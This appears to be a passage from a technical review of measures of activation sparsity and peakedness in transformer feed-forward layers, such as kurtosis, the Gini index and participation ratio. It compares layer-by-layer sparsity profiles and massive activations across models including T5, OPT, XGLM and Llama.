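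Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, compute entropy over directions instead of neurons. They measure how the neurons of a layer vary together across tokens (the covariance matrix) and find a set of perpendicular directions along which the variation is uncorrelated. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ of the matrix. Divided by their sum, they give a true entropy. Jha and Reagen also report the participation ratio, which can be read as the number of directions that carry substantial variance:

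PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

In the previous section's diagonal table, each of four tokens activates a different neuron. Three eigenvalues are equal and the fourth is zero, so the participation ratio is 3. Any rotation of the four axes would leave the ratio at 3, even if every neuron then had some activation on every token. The participation ratio therefore does not show whether individual neurons are selective.

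Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 models and found that GELU and ReLU both raise the entropy and the participation ratio above their values before the nonlinearity. The nonlinearity can still make a layer sparse, because a sparse table can have a high participation ratio. The diagonal table is as sparse as a table without empty rows can be, and it has the highest participation ratio that four tokens allow.

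### Kurtosis and skewness of one neuron

Kurtosis compares the fourth power of the deviations from the mean μ with their square:

K = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x − μ)²)²

For a normal distribution, K is 3. Many programs and papers subtract this 3 and report excess kurtosis.

Consider a neuron with activation 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is p, so its deviation is 1 − p when it fires and −p when it doesn't. This gives

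mean of (x − μ)² = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

mean of (x − μ)⁴ = p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴ = p(1 − p)(1 − 3p(1 − p))

K = (1 − 3p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged, so a neuron that fires on 1 percent of tokens has the same kurtosis as one that is silent on 1 percent. Skewness, the mean of (x − μ)³ divided by the cube of the standard deviation, distinguishes the two cases because cubing preserves the sign of x − μ.

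| Share of tokens on which the neuron fires | Kurtosis | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,998 | 100 |
| 1% | 98 | 9.8 |
| 21% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 98 | −9.8 |

Vidmar and Vratanar (2025) state in *Severe problems with kurtosis* that kurtosis is always at least the squared skewness plus one. An on/off neuron has this minimum kurtosis (9.85² + 1 ≈ 98 if it is on 1 percent of the time), so its kurtosis gives no information beyond its skewness. Kurtosis above the minimum means that the activation takes more than two values.

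A few very strong activations can dominate kurtosis. Suppose the neuron that fires with activation 1 on 1 percent of tokens also fires with activation 10 on another one in 10,000 tokens. Its kurtosis rises from 98 to about 2,540, although its activation frequency hardly changes. A sample of 5,000 tokens has a 61 percent chance of containing none of the strong activations, in which case the estimate would be about 98. If the sample contains one, the estimate is about 2,240.

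Vidmar and Vratanar found similar instability in simulations. They drew 100,000 samples from each of five distributions. For the lognormal, the most skewed of the five, the vast majority of skewness and kurtosis estimates were far from the true values even with 1,000 observations per sample. Language model studies can use far more data, but a neuron that fires on one token in 100,000 fires only about ten times in a million tokens.

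Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used 100 million tokens to look for "universal" neurons, which have a close counterpart in models trained from different random starting weights. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified. These typically had very high skewness and kurtosis, while other neurons usually had skewness near 0 and kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution.

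Gurnee and colleagues measured kurtosis on the inputs to GELU, which is more informative than measuring it on the outputs because thresholding alone can produce high kurtosis. For example, suppose a neuron's input is normally distributed with a mean two standard deviations below zero. The input has a kurtosis of 3, but after ReLU sets negative values to zero, the neuron fires on 2.3 percent of tokens and its kurtosis is about 190. High kurtosis before the nonlinearity means that the input itself has rare extreme values.

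### Does kurtosis measure a peak?

Pearson defined kurtosis in 1905, and textbooks long described it as the "peakedness" of a distribution. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that it indicates "virtually nothing about the shape of the peak" and that its only clear interpretation is the extremity of the tails. He shows that values within one standard deviation of the mean usually contribute little to it. For example, for the neuron that fires on 1 percent of tokens, the 99 percent of tokens on which it is silent contribute 0.0001 to its kurtosis of 98, and the firings contribute the rest.

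Two simple examples support Westfall. If half of all values are exactly 0 and the rest are −1 or 1, equally often, the distribution has an extremely sharp peak at 0, but its kurtosis is only 2, below that of a normal distribution. If 99.9 percent of the values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the remaining 0.1 percent are −20 or 20, the distribution has a flat top, but its kurtosis is about 300.

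Some work on language models still treats kurtosis as a measure of peakedness. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) use kurtosis to shortlist neurons for particular languages. They say that it captures "distributional peakedness and tail behavior" and cite a 1997 article by DeCarlo. DeCarlo connected high kurtosis with both heavy tails and a sharper peak for symmetric distributions with a single peak, but the activations of a rarely firing neuron are far from symmetric. Vidmar and Vratanar cite the same article as evidence that the objections to the peakedness reading were already well known in 1997, and they regard the matter as settled since Westfall.

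*Inference for Quantile Measures of Kurtosis, Peakedness and Tail-weight* (2014) measures peakedness with ratios of distances between percentiles near the center of the distribution, and tail-weight with ratios taken further out. These ratios would be hard to apply to a ReLU neuron that is inactive on 99 percent of tokens, because every percentile of its activations up to the 99th is zero.

Much of the confusion about peakedness in neurons comes from plotting the same activations in two ways. In a bar chart with one bar per neuron, a neuron with an extreme activation looks like a tall peak. In a histogram of the activations, the tall part is the large group of values near zero, and the extreme activation is far out in the tail. If peakedness means that a few activations stand out, it is what statisticians call a heavy tail. Kurtosis is a reasonable measure of it because, as Westfall argues,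 kurtosis responds to the tails of a distribution rather than its peak.

### Kurtosis across neurons

The same formula can be applied to all the neurons of a layer on one token, but it gives the same value for Single and Triple (2.33), and for Graded and Raised (1.64), because it subtracts the mean. These values are small because the kurtosis of n values can't exceed n − 2 + 1/(n − 1), which is 2.33 for four neurons and about 8,190 for a layer with 8,192.

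He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, use a version without this subtraction. They study outlier features, which are coordinates with much larger values than the others in the same layer. These make it difficult to run a model with low-precision numbers. For each coordinate j, they take the square root of its mean squared value over all inputs, which gives a typical size sⱼ. Then they compute

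K = mean of sⱼ⁴ / (mean of sⱼ²)²

across the d coordinates. The result is 1 when all coordinates have the same typical size and approaches d when one dominates.

Averaging over inputs before comparing coordinates makes a large difference. In the diagonal table, each neuron fires on one token in four, so every sⱼ is 0.5 and K is 1, the lowest possible value. In the one-column table, where neuron 1 fires on every token, the sizes are (1, 0, 0, 0) and K is 4, the highest possible value. If we computed K for each token and then averaged, both tables would score 4. He and colleagues average over inputs first, so their measure responds to coordinates that are large on much of the text but doesn't detect neurons that each fire on different tokens.

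He and colleagues also report a max-median ratio, the largest absolute value in a layer divided by the median absolute value, averaged over inputs. For Outlier, the ratio is 30 / 1.5 = 20. If more than half of the neurons in a ReLU layer output zero, the median is zero and the ratio is undefined. This doesn't affect their results because they measure the residual stream, which has no ReLU.

Following Elhage and colleagues, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* also measures excess kurtosis in the residual stream. The baseline there is near zero, because a random rotation of a long vector leaves its coordinates roughly normally distributed.

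The hidden vector of a feed-forward layer has no such baseline, and the relative sizes of its neurons' activations are partly arbitrary. Applying the rescaling of uᵢ and vᵢ from the previous section to one neuron, with a factor of 10, turns activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 1, 10) without changing the layer's output. A similar rescaling works in ReLU layers. Any measure that compares neurons can therefore show a peak that has no effect on the model's output.

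Neuroscientists have a related problem, because some brain cells fire faster than others whatever the animal sees. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, a paper on cells in a visual area of the brain, divides each cell's response by its average over all images before computing kurtosis across cells. Dividing by the average is risky in language models, where a neuron's average can be close to zero or negative. A better correction for a feed-forward layer is to multiply each activation by the length of the neuron's vᵢ. This gives the size of the neuron's contribution to the residual stream, and the factors of 10 cancel.

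### Treves–Rolls, Hoyer and Gini

The Treves–Rolls measure comes from neuroscience and compares the squared mean of N responses with the mean of their squares:

a = (Σ|rᵢ| / N)² / (Σrᵢ² / N)

The measure can be computed in two directions, across neurons or across tokens. Its value is 1 when all responses are equal and 1/N when only one is nonzero, so lower values mean sparser responses. The original formula has no absolute value signs because firing rates are never negative. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* uses a version by Willmore and Tolhurst that includes them, and they are also necessary for GELU and gated layers, where activations can be negative. Another common variant, (1 − a) / (1 − 1/N), runs from 0 for dense to 1 for sparse. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses this variant, taken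 from Vinje and Gallant, in both directions.

Hoyer published his measure in 2004 in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. It uses the same two sums:

Hoyer = (√N − Σ|rᵢ| / √(Σrᵢ²)) / (√N − 1)

The fraction Σ|rᵢ| / √(Σrᵢ²) equals √(N·a), so Hoyer and Treves–Rolls always rank vectors of the same length identically, and reporting both adds no information. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) notes that the Hoyer measure arguably captures skewness rather than sparsity, but uses it because it doesn't depend on scale.

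The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, requires sorting the absolute values from smallest to largest, r₍₁₎ to r₍N₎:

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (r₍ₖ₎ / Σ|rᵢ|) · (N − k + ½) / N

For Graded, the sum over k is (1 × 2.5 + 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 0.5) / (6 × 4) = 7/24, so Gini is 1 − 14/24 ≈ 0.42. (Jha and Reagen have a score for how top-heavy the eigenvalues are, called Eigenvalue Early Enrichment. Written out, it is exactly the Gini index of the eigenvalues.)

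| Vector | Kurtosis | Kurtosis without subtracting the mean | Treves–Rolls | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2.33 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Triple | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Graded | 1.64 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Raised | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Outlier | 2.32 | 3.96 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

If a share p of the neurons fire equally strongly and the rest are silent, Treves–Rolls equals p, the share that fire, and Gini equals 1 − p, the share that are silent. Hoyer doesn't equal either share. For example, T5 has an average of 83 active neurons out of 3,072. If those 83 fired equally strongly, Gini would be 0.97 and Hoyer would be 0.85.

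Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures using six criteria, most of them from the economics of inequality. The table shows their results for three of the measures. They define kurtosis as Σr⁴ / (Σr²)², which is He and colleagues' formula without the averaging over inputs or the factor d.

| Criterion | Change to the activations | Sparsity should | Gini | Hoyer | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
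| Robin Hood | Shift some activation from a larger neuron to a smaller one | fall | yes | yes | no |
| Scaling | Multiply all by the same number | stay the same | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to all | fall | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning | Duplicate every neuron | stay the same | yes | no | no |
| Bill Gates | Let one neuron grow without limit | rise | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies | Add silent neurons | rise | yes | yes | no |

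Only Gini satisfies all six criteria. Hoyer fails only Cloning, which matters when comparing models of different widths but not when comparing the layers of one model. Restoring the factor d to kurtosis makes it satisfy Cloning and Babies, but it still fails Robin Hood. In Hurley and Rickard's counterexample, moving 0.01 from the second value to the first changes (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2). This makes the values more equal, but their kurtosis rises from 0.656 to 0.659.

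The Treves–Rolls measure was not among the fifteen, but 1 − *a* also satisfies all six criteria. Here *a* = μ² / (μ² + σ²), where μ is the mean and σ² the variance of the absolute values. A Robin Hood shift lowers σ² without changing μ, and a rising tide raises μ without changing σ², so both increase *a*. Scaling and cloning don't change *a*. Hurley and Rickard prove that the other two criteria follow from these four.

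They seem to be partly wrong to mark Shannon entropy as failing every criterion. They list Scaling among the failures, but the formula they print divides by the total before taking logarithms, so multiplying all activations by 2 can't change the result.

Activation flatness fails the Robin Hood criterion on one of their test pairs. Going from (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4) makes the activations more equal, but flatness falls from 0.227 to 0.203, which Bhattacharya and Bojar would read as more peaked. Flatness also fails the Rising Tide criterion, because adding a constant to every activation doesn't change it.

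Treves–Rolls, Hoyer and Gini have their own weakness in GELU layers, where many tiny values can add up. Suppose a layer has 8,192 neurons, with one at 1, one at −0.17 and the rest at exactly 0. The effective number of active neurons, N·a, is 1.3. If the rest are instead at −0.004, which is GELU's output for an input of −3, the effective number rises to about 990. One way to catch this is to report a count as well. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* reports Treves–Rolls alongside the share of units below a fixed threshold.

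These measures also need a baseline. According to *Creative destruction*, a simulation of activity in mammal brain networks, a standard normal distribution has a Treves–Rolls value of 0.64. If ReLU sets the negative half to zero, the value is 0.32. An untrained ReLU layer with random weights and normally distributed inputs would therefore score about 0.32.

| Measure | Runs across | What it ignores | When to use it |
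|---|---|---|---|
| Activation flatness | Neurons, then added over prefixes | How many neurons are at the maximum; any constant that all activations share | To reproduce the XGLM results, with plots of the activations |
| Entropy of the shares | Neurons or tokens | Added silent neurons | To compare layers of the same width |
| Entropy of on/off states | Tokens | Size of activations; whether the neuron is mostly on or mostly off | To find neurons that hardly ever switch |
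| Spectral entropy and participation ratio | Directions | Which neurons carry the variance | To measure how many dimensions a layer uses |
| Kurtosis with skewness | Tokens | Shape of the distribution near its center | To find neurons with rare, strong responses, preferably before the nonlinearity and on a large sample |
| Kurtosis of typical sizes (He and colleagues) | Neurons, after averaging over inputs | Neurons that take turns | To find coordinates that are large on much of the text |
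| Max-median ratio | Neurons | Everything except the largest and the middle value | In the residual stream, not in ReLU layers |
| Treves–Rolls or Hoyer | Neurons or tokens | Sign of the activations; which neurons are active | To compare layers, with a count of active neurons; Treves–Rolls if widths differ |
| Gini | Neurons or tokens | Sign of the activations; which neurons are active | To compare layers of any width when one outlier should not decide the result |

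## How do sparsity and peakedness change from the first layer to the last?

The pattern of sparsity across layers varies between language models. In T5, more neurons fire in the first and last few layers than in between. In OPT, activations are sparser in the first half of the model than in the second. In two recent ReLU models, the most active layers are near the middle. Some published patterns differ only because researchers counted different things, but the differences among these three kinds of model seem to be real.

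### ReLU models

Li and colleagues trained T5-Base to fill in missing stretches of web text. The model has 12 encoder layers, which read the input, and 12 decoder layers, which write the output. On average, 2.7 percent of neurons were active. The share ranged from 1.1 percent in the sparsest layer (about 34 neurons per token) to 12.0 percent in the densest (about 369). The first few and last few layers tended to be denser than the rest.

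This shape was the same on training text and held-out text. It also appeared in T5 models of other sizes and in ViT, an image model. When Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, many middle layers of a 32-layer T5 had less than 1 percent of their neurons active, a level of sparsity that no layer of the shallower versions reached.

Voita and colleagues found a different pattern in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of the network. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 percent of neurons were dead. Live neurons fired least often in the layers with the most dead neurons. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often.

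Voita and colleagues leave dead neurons out of their averages, but this can't explain the disagreement with T5, because including them would make the first half of OPT's layers look even sparser and leave the second half unchanged.

The amount of text can't explain the difference either, because adding text can't increase the number of dead neurons. Li and colleagues found none in T5's first encoder layer, while Voita and colleagues used about fifty times as much text and still found thousands in OPT. Both groups counted exact zeros after ReLU, so the difference must come from the models or the kind of text. T5 and OPT differ in architecture, training task and size, and the two studies don't show which of these matters.

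### What a training penalty does to the profile

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training can change how sparsity varies with depth. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 gated layers, using ReLU for the gate. A neuron is exactly zero whenever its gate is zero, so sparsity can be measured by counting zeros, as in T5.

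To make the model sparser, they added an L1 penalty to the training objective:

objective = prediction error + c · (average absolute activation)

The average covers all layers, tokens and neurons, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Cetin and colleagues show layer-by-layer results for three values of c.

| c | Average number of active neurons, out of 5,632 | Least active layers | Most active layers |
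|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 911 | First few | Around layer 13 |
| 0.00002 | 29 | First two | Around layer 6 |
| 0.0001 | Less than 1 | First | Around layer 2, and the last layer |

Without a penalty, about 16 percent of neurons are active. (Cetin and colleagues describe this model as having "more than 20% sparsity", which is true but a large understatement, since 84 percent of its activations are zero.)

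The three models have the same architecture and training data, and Cetin and colleagues counted active neurons the same way in each. The peak still moved from layer 13 to layer 6 when they introduced the moderate penalty, while average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks barely changed, from 46.4 to 46.2 percent. They say that the peak in the early-middle layers fits earlier research that places much of a model's reasoning and knowledge retrieval there. That would explain the peak only if the penalty also moved these processes seven layers earlier, which they did not test.

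The number of dead neurons can also change while average activity stays the same. With the moderate penalty, over 30 percent of neurons were inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens. Cetin and colleagues then partly reset the gate weights of dead neurons after every step. This removed almost all of the dead neurons and spread the firing over more neurons, but the model was just as sparse as before, with an average of 29 active neurons per token.

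The number of active neurons also varies widely between tokens within each layer. The token that activates the most neurons often activates more than ten times the layer's average, and this maximum shows no consistent pattern across depth.

### A recent model with squared ReLU

Zhu and colleagues list seven of Nemotron-H-8B's feed-forward layers separately. The model has 52 blocks: 24 feed-forward layers, 24 Mamba blocks (an alternative to attention) and 4 attention blocks. The positions below count all 52. A layer's densest batch is the passage, out of 256 passages of 4,096 tokens each, in which that layer had the most active neurons.

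| Position | Average share active | Average number active, out of 21,504 | Share active in the densest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 606 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 1,430 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 882 | 4.6% |
| 27 | 13.5% | 2,905 | 15.9% |
| 32 | 8.4% | 1,806 | 9.8% |
| 47 | 3.8% | 826 | 6.2% |
| 51 | 6.4% | 1,383 | 12.1% |

Of the seven layers, the first is the sparsest and the middle one is the densest, which is nearly the opposite of T5. This pattern resembles that of Cetin and colleagues' model without a penalty, where density also peaks near the middle, at layer 13 of 28. But density does not change smoothly across layers, since position 3 is denser than position 10, and seven layers out of 24 are too few to draw a reliable curve.

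The profile depends on the text, especially near the output (last column). At position 51, one passage activated nearly twice the average share of neurons, while the densest passage at position 1 was only half a percentage point above the average.

### XGLM

Bhattacharya and Bojar studied four XGLM models with 568 million to 7.5 billion parameters. They used translated sentence pairs, pairing English with Czech, French, German or Hindi, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prefix. The average activation frequency dropped near the output, most sharply for English, French and German. The standard deviation of the frequencies rose near both the input and the output. From this they conclude that the layers at both ends are far sparser than those in the middle, and that the middle layers are denser in larger models.

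Near the input, this conclusion depends entirely on the standard deviation, because the average stays close to 1. If the frequencies f have an average of m, their standard deviation can't be very large. Each f is between 0 and 1, so f² is at most f, and

variance = (mean of f²) − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

For m = 0.99, the standard deviation is at most about 10 percentage points. It reaches this maximum when 1 percent of the neurons are always zero and the others never are, and it is hard to call such a layer sparse.

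The drop near the output is a real change in the activations, but it may not mean that fewer neurons fire. In a common 32-bit implementation, GELU's output rounds to zero only for inputs below about −5.5. If the inputs to a layer's neurons are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, almost none are below −5.5. If the standard deviation is 3, about 3.3 percent are, and the average frequency falls from 1 to 0.97. Half of the inputs are negative in both cases, so the drop could occur just because inputs are larger in magnitude near the output.

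Bhattacharya and Bojar found a similar pattern in the frequency of nonzero values in the combinator sublayer. No nonlinearity acts on this sublayer's output, so an exact zero there is a numerical coincidence, and the frequency is unrelated to neurons firing.

The activation flatness scores are more informative because they depend on the sizes of the activations. In the detector sublayer, flatness decreased with depth in all four models. In plots for the 2.9B model, the activations look fairly uniform in layers 1 and 27 and concentrated on certain neurons in layers 45 and 48. The later layers therefore seem to be more peaked, although one growing outlier is enough to lower the flatness score.

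In the combinator sublayer, flatness dipped near layer 20 in every model and every language, even though the models have different depths. The 1.7B and 2.9B models have the same widths, but the 1.7B model has 24 layers and the 2.9B model has 48, so layer 20 is 83 percent of the way through the smaller model and 42 percent of the way through the larger. If the dip marked a stage of processing that scaled with depth, it should be near layer 40 in the 2.9B model. Bhattacharya and Bojar interpret the dip as more focused firing along specific dimensions, but this doesn't explain why the layer number stays the same.

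### Gated models without exact zeros

For models with SiLU or GELU gates, the best layer-by-layer results use the top-p rule. Szatkowski and colleagues call these results the critical sparsity of each layer, but they use the same p in all layers. The results therefore show how concentrated the activations are in each layer, but not how many could be removed from that layer alone before the model's accuracy suffered.

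In LLaDA-8B, sparsity on the programming test HumanEval was highest in the earliest and latest layers and slightly lower in the middle layers. The average was around 80 percent.

Szatkowski and colleagues also compared the sets of neurons that top-p kept in successive steps of generation. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was very high in the first few layers, fell until about four-fifths of the way through the model, and then rose slightly. Only some of the words change between steps, so this pattern would make sense if early layers depend mainly on the token itself and later ones more on the surrounding text. The sparsity percentages don't show this difference because they are high in both the first and last layers.

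Sparsity is similar in all layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 separate small feed-forward networks (the experts) and uses only 8 of them for each token. Sparsity was measured within each expert and then averaged over the layer's experts, some of which were much sparser than the average. A count over all the neurons in a layer would give very high sparsity everywhere, because the routing skips 120 of the 128 experts, or 94 percent, for each token.

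Szatkowski and colleagues mention that Google's Gemma 3n includes layers designed with activation sparsity in mind. A depth profile of such a model would reflect both where its designers put the sparsity and what the model learned.

No one has published layer-by-layer kurtosis values for GPT-2 to compare with these results. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the kurtosis of each neuron's input by layer for a 24-layer GPT2-medium model, but did not report values for individual layers. In their main comparison, they ranked each neuron against the others in its own layer, which removes any difference between layers.

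Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT2-small, GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M, neurons with a very high activation frequency were mostly in the first quarter of the network. They counted a neuron as active only when its activation was above zero, so the small negative outputs of GELU did not inflate the frequencies. Almost all of these high-frequency neurons had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions, so when such a neuron fires, it reduces the part of the residual stream that made it fire.

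This and the OPT results could both be true if an early layer contains many dead neurons, many that fire rarely and a few that fire on nearly every token. The layer's average firing rate would be low, but its most active neurons would still be among the most active in the model.

### Massive activations

A few values in the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers call them massive activations, although they are not activations of feed-forward neurons. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) repeats a rule of thumb from earlier work that a value is massive if its absolute size is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median of its layer. Such values occur in a small, fixed set of coordinates, usually at the first token or at separators such as periods and line breaks.

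*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", in which the large values are mainly at "Summer" and the first period. These two tokens have little in common in meaning.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values develop in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward layers add them to the residual stream. They stay there because later layers only add to the stream, and the middle layers contribute amounts typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or more layers cancel them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

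| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear at | Massive activations disappear at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Feed-forward layer 2 | Feed-forward layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Feed-forward layers 4 and 5 | Feed-forward layer 27 and attention in layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Feed-forward layer 5 | Feed-forward layers 45 to 47 and attention in layer 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Feed-forward layer 7 | Feed-forward layers 35 and 36 |
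| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Feed-forward layer 7 | Attention in layer 40 |

(Sun and colleagues number attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so their block 14 is feed-forward layer 7 here.)

This process has different depth profiles in the residual stream and in the feed-forward outputs. The largest value in the residual stream jumps in an early layer, stays high through the middle layers and drops near the end. The largest value in each feed-forward layer's output is high only where the massive activations appear or disappear. The residual stream can therefore stay peaked across many middle layers even if the feed-forward layers there produce no unusually large values.

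### How a feed-forward layer produces them

The gated design is what makes such large values possible. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that SiLU passes on the gate values of the affected tokens almost unchanged. The activation of neuron i is then approximately

(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x)

In the neurons that matter most, gᵢ and uᵢ point along nearly the same line, so the activation grows with the square of how well the input matches them. These neurons also have unusually large output weights in the affected coordinates. Added up over all neurons, the layer's output in such a coordinate is roughly

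λ(s · x)²

where s is a direction of length 1 and λ is a large constant.

The model first rescales x to length √d, where d is the width of the residual stream. If θ is the angle between x and s, the output is λ · d · cos²θ. In Llama 2 7B, where d is 4,096, an input that points exactly along s gives 4,096λ. A random input gives about λ on average, because cos²θ averages 1/d over random directions. The affected coordinates have nearly the same s but different values of λ, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

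*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of quadratic behavior and attributes the output to a few columns of the layer's last matrix, each of which is the vᵢ of one neuron. A massive activation therefore begins with a few neurons that respond very strongly to a few tokens, even though it looks like a property of the residual stream.

### Why the first token needs separate treatment

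Once a token has a massive activation, the rescaling before each later layer greatly shrinks its other coordinates. For example, if a vector has 4,096 coordinates, with one at 1,000 and the rest at 1, rescaling changes the large coordinate to about 63.9 and the others to about 0.064. Without the large coordinate, the others would have stayed at 1.

According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input after the layer where the jump occurs. Later feed-forward layers therefore receive nearly the same input at the start of every text, so each of their neurons has nearly the same activation there. A neuron that is strongly active at this position would be about as active if the text began with a different word, so its activation there is little evidence that it responds to a pattern in the text.

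If the texts are 2,048 tokens long, the first token hardly affects average sparsity because it is only one token in 2,048. But it can have a large effect on kurtosis. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a standard normal distribution except at the first token, where it is always 100. Without the first token, the neuron's kurtosis is 3. With it, the variance is about 5.9 and the kurtosis about 1,400. Judged by kurtosis alone, this neuron would look like a good candidate for a detector of something rare.

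Gurnee and colleagues excluded beginning-of-text tokens, padding and line breaks when they compared neurons between models, though they still mention 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-text token. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) instead plots kurtosis across layers for the first position alone, in GPT-2 and Llama models.

In models trained for sparsity, the number of neurons that fire also depends on a token's position. Cetin and colleagues found that far more neurons fire on the very first tokens of a sequence, and that the number then drops rapidly. They used sequences of 2,048 tokens, whereas Bhattacharya and Bojar used prefixes of single sentences. All of the XGLM results therefore come from early positions, where activity may be least typical of longer texts.

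### How much these peaks vary between models

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured the largest residual-stream value in each layer of nine Pythia models and divided it by the layer's median. The highest ratio was 83 in the 14M-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4B model and 3,200 in the 12B model. They used only ten passages of text, but the ratios varied little between them, with an average standard error of about 2 percent.

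The first one to three layers and the last one or two had much lower ratios than the middle layers. This difference appeared only during training. In the early and late layers, the ratio usually peaked during training and then declined, while in the middle layers it was still rising when training ended. With more training, the ratio would probably have varied even more across layers.

Changes to the architecture can make the peaks much smaller. In a small pilot experiment in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), adding a gate to attention reduced the average largest value from 74.9 to 36.2. The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which a gate reduced the largest value from 1,053 to 125. Sun and colleagues also suppressed massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text, so a good language model does not need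 a tall peak in the middle of the residual stream.

### Is there a massive activation in XGLM?

In the first combinator sublayer of XGLM 2.9B, coordinate 1849 had the maximum on every prefix, so it can't be detecting a particular word or language. A maximum that stays at the same coordinate regardless of the text is typical of massive activations.

Massive activations usually affect only a few tokens, but coordinate 1849 was the largest at the end of every prefix, whether the last token was a word, part of a word or a period. Massive activations can also be thousands of times larger than the rest, while coordinate 1849 may have been the largest without being extreme, since Bhattacharya and Bojar attribute the visible peak in their plot to coordinate 218.

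A simpler explanation is that the layer's bias term adds a large constant to coordinate 1849 for every token. One could test this by subtracting each coordinate's average output and checking whether 1849 still has the largest value. If it doesn't, the coordinate was only adding a constant. Determining whether it is a massive activation would also require comparing its size with the median, separately for the first token and the others.

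### The profiles compared

| Source | Model | Text | Measure | Change from first layer to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | T5-Base | Web text | Share of activations above zero | 1.1% to 12.0%; first and last few layers densest |
| Voita and colleagues | OPT, 125M to 66B | Over 20 million tokens from varied sources | Dead neurons | Only in the first half; over 70% in some layers of the 66B model |
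| Voita and colleagues | OPT, 125M to 66B | Same | Activation frequency of live neurons | Lowest in the layers with the most dead neurons |
| Cetin and colleagues | Gated ReLU, 1.5B, no penalty | Web text | Active neurons per token | First few layers lowest; peak near layer 13 of 28 |
| Cetin and colleagues | Same, moderate penalty | Web text | Active neurons per token | First two layers lowest; peak near layer 6 |
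| Cetin and colleagues | Same, strong penalty | Web text | Active neurons per token | First layer lowest; peaks near layer 2 and at the last layer |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nemotron-H-8B | Web text | Share of activations above zero | 2.8% at position 1, 13.5% at 27, 6.4% at 51 |
| Bhattacharya and Bojar | XGLM, 568M to 7.5B | Prefixes of sentences in five languages | Share of GELU outputs that are not zero | Close to 1, with a drop near the output; standard deviation higher at both ends |
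| Bhattacharya and Bojar | XGLM, 568M to 7.5B | Same | Flatness, detector sublayer | Decreases with depth |
| Bhattacharya and Bojar | XGLM, 568M to 7.5B | Same | Flatness, combinator sublayer | Dips near layer 20 in every model |
| Szatkowski and colleagues | LLaDA-8B | Programming problems | Top-p sparsity, same p in all layers | Highest at both ends; average around 80% |
| Szatkowski and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Standard benchmarks | Top-p sparsity within experts | Nearly constant |
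| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 and Pythia-160M | 100 million tokens | Activation frequency | Neurons with very high frequency mostly in the first quarter |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama and Qwen | Natural text | Largest values in the residual stream | Jump in an early layer, plateau, drop near the end |
| Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues | Pythia, 14M to 12B | Ten passages | Largest residual-stream value divided by the median | Much higher in the middle than at the ends |

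### Which disagreements come from the measure?

The table's results for T5 and XGLM are not comparable, because the measure counts GELU's small negative outputs as active in XGLM. These results show the sharpest contradiction in the table, with the first and last layers densest in T5 but supposedly sparsest in XGLM. Counting positive inputs to GELU instead would give an XGLM profile that could reasonably be compared with T5's.

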